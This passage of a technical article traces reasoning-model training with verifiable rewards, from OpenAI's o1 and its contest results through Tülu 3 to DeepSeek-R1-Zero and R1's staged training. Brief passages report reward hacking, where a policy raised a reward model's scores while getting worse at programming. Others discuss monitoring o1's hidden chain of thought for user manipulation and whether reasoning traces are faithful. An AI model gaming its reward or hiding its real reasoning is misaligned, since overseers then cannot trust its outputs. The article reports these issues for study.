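o1 had most of its lead with a single sample. Voting across extra samples added 9 points, and the scorer brought the total gain to about 19. OpenAI's statement that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States is based on its 93% score, for which o1 wrote 1,000 solutions to every problem. The scorer is a reward model, since it had to rank the solutions without seeing the answer key. OpenAI didn't explain how it trained the scorer.

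Voting helped GPT-4o much less, as one would expect of a model that rarely gets the right answer. The gains from voting also level off as samples are added. According to Stanford course slides (2026), voting raised the score of Minerva, an earlier model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, but the improvement stopped before 100 samples.

o1 improved on other tests with checkable answers too. A single sample scored 94.8% on MATH, against 60.3% for GPT-4o, and 77.3% against 50.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Human raters who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o strongly preferred it for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. This pattern is what training on checkable problems would produce, although it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o1 that way.

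### Programming contests, and how much the selection strategy added

OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website whose ratings work like those in chess. A 400-point lead means roughly a 91% chance of beating the other player. All the contests took place after the cut-off for o1's training data. The earliest were from December 2023, so the cut-off should also exclude the 2024 AIME, held early that year.

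The table includes later results from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from February 2025:

| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
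| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8th |

o1-ioi is a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further, by reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). It competed live under the contestants' rules, with ten hours for six problems and at most 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile.

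Part of that score came from a procedure OpenAI's engineers designed by hand. IOI problems consist of subtasks, and contestants keep their best score on each. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs per subtask. It also wrote programs to generate random test inputs and others to check whether an input obeyed the problem's rules. It kept 256 inputs that at least 75% of these checkers accepted, ran the candidates on them, and grouped the candidates that gave identical outputs on every input. A formula ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for errors on the generated inputs or the public tests. The system then submitted programs from the top groups, rotating through the subtasks from hardest to easiest.

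Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 points on average, so the strategy added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no strategy, o1-ioi scored 362.14, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the strategy didn't select enough of them within 50 tries.

o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, made most of this machinery unnecessary. For each of the same IOI problems, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most test-time compute. This scored 395.64 points, enough for gold. o3 had also picked up some of the checking that the engineers had previously built by hand. For example, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the outputs of the two on small inputs. According to the *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning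 Models* paper, such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning, without engineers specifying them.

The paper concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning doesn't need strategies designed for one domain. The o3 result supports this, but o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI didn't report how o3 would score with o1-ioi's strategy added. Sampling 1,024 programs and keeping 50 is itself a crude selection strategy. The test was also retrospective, though OpenAI checked that the problems were not in o3's training data.

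Hand-built pipelines remained useful for other models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that samples many solutions, groups them by behaviour, ranks them and rotates submissions, much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download.

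### What outsiders guessed

With so little disclosed, researchers tried to work out the recipe from OpenAI's wording and the two curves. Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides, collected four candidates, which they called "suspects":

- **Guess and check.** The training loop resembles those of STaR and ReFT.
- **Process rewards.** A learned model scores each reasoning step.
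- **Search.** The system branches into several possible next steps and follows the promising ones, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in board games.
- **Learning to correct.** Training includes examples in which a model finds and repairs its own mistakes.

Many people first suspected that o1 used search. In *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, published in his newsletter Interconnects soon after the launch, Lambert described o1 as searching while it answers and assumed that OpenAI had trained it with process rewards, which are rewards for intermediate steps. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, also combined search with process rewards, and proposed training the model on the data that the search produced.

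By early December, Lambert had changed his mind. He argued in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* that a single model, a lot of reinforcement learning and a large set of problems with checkable answers could explain everything OpenAI had shown. Search over reasoning steps seemed impractical to him because ordinary language doesn't divide neatly into steps that a program can branch from and verify.

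The test-time curve was the main obstacle to this view, since it seemed to show that OpenAI could control how much o1 searched. Lambert pointed out that OpenAI could have produced such a curve without any such control, by sampling many answers to every problem, sorting them by length and plotting the accuracy of each length group. However, OpenAI's post mentions a "maximal test-time compute setting", which suggests that OpenAI did have some control, even if only over the length of the chain of thought.

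Later evidence suggests that o1 does not use search when answering. The February 2025 paper describes o1 as testing and refining its programs "over the course of a single sample", and describes the sampling and grouping used for o1-ioi as added outside the model. Whether OpenAI used search to produce o1's training data is still unknown.

There is no comparable evidence on whether o1 was trained with process rewards. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 on many reasoning benchmarks without them, so they weren't necessary for that performance, but OpenAI may still have used them.

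Guess and check has the best support, though the evidence is indirect. When OpenAI launched a fine-tuning service in December 2024, its head of research said the service used the reinforcement learning algorithms behind o1. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a grader and applies policy-gradient updates. These statements suggest that o1's training loop looked much like those in the previous section, but they don't identify the exact algorithm or the rewards o1 received.

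o1 clearly corrects itself, but OpenAI never explained how the model learned to do so. Lambert guessed that other language models had located the errors in failed attempts and written corrected continuations for o1 to learn from. However, his own team had seen phrases like "wait, let me check that" appear when they ran RLVR far longer than was useful, and OpenAI reported that o3's self-checking came from reinforcement learning. Special correction data may therefore have helped o1, but a model can probably learn to correct itself without it.

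### The hidden chain of thought

OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning, which limited what outsiders could learn from it. The main reason it gave was safety. If the chain of thought is an honest and readable record, developers can monitor it, for instance for signs that the model is manipulating a user. OpenAI argued that this requires letting the model write its thoughts unaltered. The company therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also listed user experience and "competitive advantage" among its considerations.

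The same post reports better safety results from teaching o1-preview OpenAI's rules and how to reason about them in its chain of thought. This seems to conflict with leaving the thoughts unaltered. The two may be compatible if OpenAI taught the model to think about the rules without penalising it for undesirable thoughts, but the post doesn't explain the distinction.

On the day of the launch, the software developer Willison (2024) objected to o1's hidden reasoning tokens in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Developers had to pay for these tokens but could not read them, and OpenAI recommended allowing about 25,000 of them for a suitable prompt. Willison called hiding them "a big step backwards" for anyone who needs to understand how a model reached its answer. He took OpenAI's reference to "competitive advantage" to mean that it wanted to stop rivals from training their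 own models on o1's reasoning.

o1 itself is now obsolete. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 July 2025 as the shutdown date for o1-preview and 23 October 2026 for o1. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI no longer listed o1 among the models awaiting shutdown, so outside researchers can probably no longer run the model whose training they tried to reconstruct.

### Tülu 3: a published recipe with modest gains

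In November 2024, two months after o1's launch, the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3, which gave RLVR its name. Unlike OpenAI, the institute published nearly everything needed to repeat the work, including the training data, the code and the models from each intermediate stage. Lambert and colleagues presented RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods such as STaR. Their main addition was to train on several kinds of checkable task at once, as the last stage in building a general-purpose assistant.

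The team started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied supervised fine-tuning, then Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. They then applied RLVR, using PPO. They initialized PPO's value model from a reward model, which worked better than initializing it from the policy, so training still used a reward model even though it no longer set the reward. Responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and any that reached the limit without finishing received a score of −10.

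The three tests below correspond to the three kinds of training problem. IFEval measures whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

| Model size | Test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | 84.3% | 87.6% |
| | MATH | 42.0% | 43.7% |
| | IFEval | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| 70 billion | GSM8K | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| | MATH | 62.3% | 63.0% |
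| | IFEval | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| 405 billion | GSM8K | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| | MATH | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| | IFEval | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The largest gain was 7.4 points on MATH for the biggest model, but 3.5 of those points made up for a drop during DPO from the 63.4% it had scored after supervised fine-tuning. The results may also be slightly inflated, because the team chose which version of the 8-billion-parameter model to keep based on its MATH and IFEval scores.

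Averaged over all the tests, RLVR added about one point to the largest model and less than half a point to the other two. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score usually fell. Some runs of the smallest model reached 89.4% on GSM8K but did worse on other tests. Starting RLVR from the model as it was before DPO, rather than after, eventually earned as much reward on the training problems but usually gave lower test scores.

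These gains were much smaller than o1's jump on the AIME. Tülu 3 cut off responses at a small fraction of the length that o1 could use, and its largest run lasted 46 hours on 256 GPUs. It showed that RLVR could slightly improve an already well-trained model with a modest amount of compute. At the end of 2024, it was still an open question whether the same kind of reward could produce a model like o1.

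### OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service

On 6 December 2024, the second day of the product announcements collected in *12 days*, OpenAI introduced its Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) programme, which let selected customers train its reasoning models on their own tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models* names two early users: Thomson Reuters, which used RFT for a legal assistant, and Berkeley Lab, which used it for research on rare genetic diseases. OpenAI promised that customers could create an expert model with very little training data.

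The customer's grader can combine several checks. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model answers questions about a company's security policy. Each answer contains a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string comparison gives the label 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, while a second language model rates the explanation from 0 to 1 against written criteria. The reward is the average of the two scores, so a wrong label with an explanation rated 1 still receives 0.5.

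Only the first half of that reward is verifiable, but OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* says a task must be clear and have verifiable answers. It recommends the method for tasks where experts agree on the ideal output.

OpenAI had planned a public launch for early 2025. According to its *Fine-tuning updates*, it eventually opened the service for o4-mini, a small reasoning model released that April. The announcement cites a 40% improvement on tax and accounting tasks at the company Accordance but gives no details of the test. In April 2026, Microsoft was still expanding its own version, adding training regions and more models to use as graders (Microsoft, 2026).

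A month later, OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start training jobs from 6 January 2027. RFT has probably ended already, because o4-mini, the only model the guide listed for it, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

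## DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning from a base model (January 2025)

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed that verifiable rewards could produce a model like o1. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, from a base model using GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning. It rewarded only correct answers and a fixed output format. Single-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with the 74.4% OpenAI had reported for o1.

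DeepSeek first described the run in a January 2025 preprint. That September, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which added the training settings and a description of the problems.

### The starting model and the prompt

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese.

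DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human solutions would limit the model. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, people often leave out their checking and rethinking when they write a solution. A model that learns to reproduce such solutions gets little practice at either.

A base model continues the text it is given, so DeepSeek put every problem into the same short template. The template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant solves it, first reasoning inside one pair of tags and then giving the answer inside another. The problem follows as the user's message, and the model writes the assistant's reply.

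DeepSeek omitted problem-solving advice from the prompt template, such as an instruction to check the result, to see which habits developed in training. But the template does tell the model to reason before answering, so R1-Zero did not have to learn to produce a chain of thought without being told to.

### The reward

The reward is the sum of two parts with equal weight:

*r* = *r*_accuracy + *r*_format

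For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The format reward depends on whether the model put its reasoning inside the right tags. DeepSeek did not publish the format reward's exact values.

Suppose the format reward is also 1 or 0. Early in training, all 16 solutions to a hard problem may be wrong, but perhaps 12 of them use the tags correctly. The mean reward is then 0.75, and GRPO gives those 12 an advantage of +0.58 and the other four −1.73, so the policy can learn the format even from problems it can't solve. Once every solution uses the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each score. Subtracting the mean cancels it, and only correctness affects the advantages.

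DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning, either for final answers or for single steps. It wanted to avoid the risk of reward hacking and the extra computation and complexity of retraining such a model. It later documented a case of reward hacking in which scores from a helpfulness reward model kept rising while the policy got worse at programming contests.

### The problems

The supplement lists four kinds of reasoning problem:

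| Type | Number | Content | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and contest problems, up to international Olympiad level | Compare the final number, expression or equation with the reference |
| Code | 17,000 | Programming contest problems and bug fixes | Run the program on tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them in chemistry | Compare the chosen option with the reference |
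| Logic | 15,000 | Brain teasers, ciphers, deduction and number puzzles | Compare the option or number with the reference |

The contest programs had to be fast as well as correct, because the hidden tests covered both. For the bug fixes, DeepSeek took real issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. The model received a description of the problem, the faulty code and a set of tests that the code failed, and it had to repair the code so that all the tests passed. (The size of the code set is unclear. The table in the supplement gives 17,000 for both kinds together, but the text describes 17,000 contest problems and another 8,000 bug fixes.)

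DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It could include an Olympiad problem only if the problem had a final answer that a program could check against a reference answer.

More than a quarter of the problems were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, and some of the logic puzzles were multiple-choice too. A random guess on a science question earns the accuracy reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. ReFT's rhombus example showed how a wrong calculation can earn the reward on such questions. DeepSeek did not report how much each type of problem contributed to the result, so it's hard to tell whether rewarding lucky guesses harmed training.

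### One training step

DeepSeek counts each update of the policy as one step. A step uses 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in all. To save time, the program samples the rollouts for 16 steps at once:

1. The current policy writes 8,192 rollouts, drawing each token from its predicted probabilities without sharpening or flattening them. A rollout can be up to 32,768 tokens long, 16 times the limit for Tülu 3.
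2. The verifiers score every rollout, and GRPO compares each score with the others for the same problem.
3. The program splits the rollouts at random into 16 batches of 512 and updates the policy once with each batch.
4. The updated policy writes the next 8,192 rollouts.

By the last of the 16 updates, the policy has changed 15 times since it generated the rollouts. The probability ratios are then no longer exactly 1, so clipping could affect this run, unlike the first GRPO run. DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero do not include the clipping limit.

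The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient β of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in the first GRPO run. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty only discouraged the policy from moving too far from a recent version of itself. Over a whole run, the policy could end up very far from V3-Base. DeepSeek updated the reference model because it expected the policy to change a great deal over thousands of steps, and a fixed reference would have limited exploration.

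Training lasted 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million rollouts. It took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, more than eight times the GPU-hours of the largest Tülu 3 run.

The reported number of passes through the training data doesn't match the reported number of problems. With 32 problems per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 problems, counting repeats. Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes, which implies a set of about 208,000 problems. The four types in the table add up to only 80,000, which would make it about four passes. DeepSeek has not explained the mismatch, so anyone trying to repeat the run would have to guess which figure is right.

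### Results

The most informative comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model using supervised fine-tuning and more conventional reinforcement learning. Differences between R1-Zero and V3 therefore come from post-training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese high-school Olympiad) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) | 90.2% | 95.9% |
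| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing existing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a model) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero did better on the kinds of tasks it had trained on and much worse on general requests. V3-Base had scored 58.6% on IFEval, so the training seems to have made the model worse at following instructions. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the reward did not discourage either problem.

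With voting, R1-Zero scored 86.7% on the AIME, above the 83.3% that o1 achieved with 64 votes. The average human contestant scores 37.8%. In programming, o1 was well ahead, scoring 63.4% on LiveCodeBench.

The single-sample AIME score is less certain than it looks, because the January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports 71.0%. Neither version explains the difference, and the voting score is the same in both. Chance is an unlikely cause, because with the 64 samples per problem that DeepSeek used for the *Nature* version, random variation should move the average by only a point or two. R1-Zero's GPQA score also rose between the versions, from 73.3% to 75.8%, while its scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces did not change. DeepSeek may have repeated the AIME and GPQA tests under different conditions, since a different version of the model would probably have changed the other scores too.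 Both AIME figures are a large improvement on 15.6%, but only the higher one puts R1-Zero above o1 on a single sample.

Most of the improvement on MATH came from harder problems. The benchmark sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and R1-Zero quickly reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest. Over the whole run, it went from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. MATH-500 has only about 100 level 5 problems, but a 35-point gain is far too large to be noise.

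### Longer answers

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the reward did not depend on length. This is probably because GRPO reinforces whatever successful rollouts contain. If solutions with an extra check are correct slightly more often, checks become more common and the answers get longer.

DeepSeek thinks GRPO's treatment of the KL penalty also helped. In PPO, the penalty accumulates over the answer, which can discourage long answers.

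DeepSeek had first tried the method on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers got longer too, but became repetitive, and accuracy on the AIME did not improve meaningfully. The method began to work with models of 32 billion parameters or more.

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. A solution that hits the limit usually has no final answer and earns no accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably caused some promising long attempts to fail. Guo and colleagues describe the growth in thinking time as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That seems fair for the gradual growth, but the jump came after the engineers raised the length limit.

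### The "aha moment"

The best-known passage from the R1 paper comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and gets:

*x*⁴ − 2*ax*² − *x* + (*a*² − *a*) = 0

Then it writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again.

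There was good reason to be careful here, because squaring can introduce false solutions. Of the four real roots of the new equation, only (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2 solves the original. But the model's second attempt begins by squaring both sides again, and DeepSeek's excerpt ends before the answer. The excerpt shows that the model had started to write like someone reconsidering a solution, but not that reconsidering helped.

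DeepSeek also counted ten words that often signal reflection, chosen by three people and including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "but" and "however". Their total count rose five- to sevenfold during training. But "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

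The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because longer answers contain more of nearly every word and DeepSeek does not mention correcting for length. Words like "but" and "however" also have many uses besides reflection, and a fivefold rise is possible only if some of the listed words were present from the start. The spikes in "wait" came around the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the higher limit may have contributed.

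Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, doubts that such text reveals how the model solves a problem. He argues in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that training on final answers rewards every token of a successful solution, including its dead ends, so there is little reason to think the model learned a proper process. He overlooks, as Zhang does in worrying about ungraded steps, that sound reasoning earns the reward more often. His argument is stronger against reading the chain of thought as a faithful record, because the reward did not depend on faithfulness.

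### Did the reasoning come from reinforcement learning alone?

R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate, but every training problem came with a reference answer or a set of tests. The preprint's statement that the model developed its reasoning "without any supervised data" is therefore wrong if taken literally. The *Nature* version claims only that the method needs no reasoning examples labelled by people.

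Even the narrower claim applies only to the training after pretraining. DeepSeek had already trained V3-Base on a great deal of mathematics and code, and acknowledges that this included a significant amount of written reasoning. It says that pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

As Kambhampati points out, GRPO needs at least one correct attempt in the group, so it depends on the base model already solving the problem some of the time. If the base model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, its average on the AIME, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts is 93%. The chance falls to 1.6% for a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts.

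DeepSeek says it pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. However, it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI models, and V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly.

According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025, soon after R1's release, said that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure of this, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the training method was good enough without such examples.

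The dates also make it unlikely that V3-Base learned its reasoning from o1. V3-Base's pretraining data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, and OpenAI never showed users o1's full chain of thought. Answers from earlier OpenAI models could still have taught V3-Base to lay out a solution step by step.

In a control experiment before o1's launch, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 contest, which took place after both models existed, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So reinforcement learning can produce large gains in a model that has never seen o1's outputs, although 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's result.

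The experiment also complicates DeepSeek's explanation that its early attempts failed because the models were too small. Qwen2-Math-7B has about as many parameters as the smaller of the two models that failed, so its specialised training in mathematics may have made the difference. If so, a base model's training data matters as well as its size, which is further evidence against crediting reinforcement learning alone.

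Outsiders can't examine V3-Base's training data because DeepSeek has not published it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired its data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post introducing a published critique of the *Nature* article, objects that the opaque data makes the work difficult to reproduce.

### Had the model seen the test problems?

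A model that has read a test problem and its solution during pretraining may recall the answer instead of working it out. To prevent this, DeepSeek removed any pretraining text that shared a sequence of ten consecutive words or tokens with a test question or its reference solution. In mathematics alone, this removed about six million texts. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek took mathematics problems only from contests held before 2023 and applied the same filter to them.

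DeepSeek admits that the filter can't catch reworded test problems and warns that this may affect tests published before 2024. The 2024 AIME is also at risk, although the warning doesn't cover it. The contest was held early that year, so people had several months to discuss the problems online before V3-Base's training data ended in July.

The Chinese Olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after that date, so memory of the problems can't explain the score. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the problems, about twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, though a single contest is a small sample. DeepSeek also tested the 2025 AIME, but with R1, which starts from the same base model as R1-Zero. R1 solved 75% of the 2025 problems, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems. If leaked problems raised the 2024 scores, the effect was probably small.

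## DeepSeek-R1, its four training stages and its distilled models

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it handled general requests badly. DeepSeek-R1, which the company released at the same time, starts from the same base model but goes through four stages of training that address these faults:

| Stage | Training | Main purpose | Resulting model |
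|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT on thousands of edited R1-Zero solutions | Readable reasoning | Dev1 |
| Reasoning RL | GRPO with verifiable rewards, including one for keeping to one language | Accuracy without mixed languages | Dev2 |
| Large-scale SFT | SFT on about 800,000 samples, a fifth of them general | Writing and other general skills | Dev3 |
| Final RL | GRPO with verifiable rewards, plus preference rewards near the end | Helpfulness and safety | R1 |

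### The cold start

To make the cold-start examples, DeepSeek collected thousands of problems and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each. A program kept the solutions that reached the right answer in a readable format and discarded those that repeated themselves or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more solutions in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero usually gave only an answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek-V3 added a short worked solution for the user.

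DeepSeek needed tests for the programming problems because the contest websites Codeforces and AtCoder don't publish theirs. For 7,655 problems, it had an older model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then used contestants' correct programs to remove faulty tests, and from the rest selected tests that contestants' incorrect programs failed. This selection makes it less likely that a wrong program will pass every test, as one passed all three in the earlier Fibonacci example.

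DeepSeek's motive for the cold start was mainly commercial. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek thought users would find reasoning more engaging if it read like one person's thoughts, so R1 writes "I" more often. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and say the style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. R1's conversational tone is therefore poor evidence of what reinforcement learning alone produces.

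### Reinforcement learning with a language reward

The reasoning stage used nearly the same settings as R1-Zero, but DeepSeek added a third part to the reward:

*r*_language = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

The language-consistency reward is verifiable because a program can count the words in the target language. It has the most influence on problems the model has already mastered. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a problem are correct and well formatted, but half contain 2% foreign words. If the accuracy and format rewards are worth 1 each, the total rewards are 3.00 and 2.98. GRPO subtracts the mean of 2.99 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as if half the answers had been wrong.

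DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the model's language consistent during training, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the reward, a loss DeepSeek accepted for the sake of readability. The training problems were all in Chinese or English, and R1 may still reason in English when a user writes in another language.

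DeepSeek also set the clipping limit ε to 10, compared with 0.2 in ReFT. A rollout with a positive advantage can then become 11 times as likely before clipping removes the incentive to raise its probability further. Clipping never applies to a rollout with a negative advantage, because the lower limit on the probability ratio is −9 and the ratio can't be negative. Guo and colleagues report that a lower ε can cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one can make training unstable.

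### Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples

DeepSeek next used the model from the reasoning stage to produce training data. It sampled several solutions to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For some problems that a rule couldn't check, DeepSeek-V3 compared the answer with the reference. Such a comparison isn't a verifiable reward in the strict sense, although Guo and colleagues found it robust for short, well-defined answers.

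| Type | Samples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The general samples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took many of them from V3's training data and added software engineering tasks such as program repair and web development.

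DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set for two to three passes, instead of continuing from Dev2. The new model therefore benefited from the earlier reinforcement learning only through the solutions Dev2 had written. STaR had done the same on a small scale, restarting from the original GPT-J in every round.

### Adding preference rewards

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept the verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and used two reward models for general requests. It used the reward models only in the last 400 steps because longer training on their scores could lead to reward hacking.

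DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that the preferred answers were not longer overall than the rejected ones, to keep the reward model from simply favouring length. It trained the safety reward model on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

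The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety model also scores the chain of thought. OpenAI had decided not to train o1's chain of thought to comply with its policies, so that it could monitor the model's reasoning.

### What each stage contributed

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
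| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IFEval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

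(Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval, has a language model compare answers to general requests.)

Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on the AIME, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small size of the cold-start dataset. But DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning V3-Base rather than R1-Zero, and V3-Base had scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. So imitating a few thousand good solutions took the base model most of the way to R1-Zero's score. The cold start also improved instruction following by 25 points.

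The reasoning stage recovered 15 points on the AIME but had little effect on general requests. Training on the 800,000 samples then improved code editing the most, probably because of the added software engineering data.

In the final stage, R1's score rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the improvement, because V3 had judged the helpfulness model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, so the final stage optimised something close to what the test measures. However, R1 also did well in human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. On 24 January 2025, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

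Guo and colleagues call the final stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal. That description fits the AIME result but not Codeforces, where the model's rating rose by 283 points, giving it roughly an 84% chance of beating the earlier version. Further training on checkable problems may explain the Codeforces gain, since the first 1,300 steps of the stage used no preference rewards.

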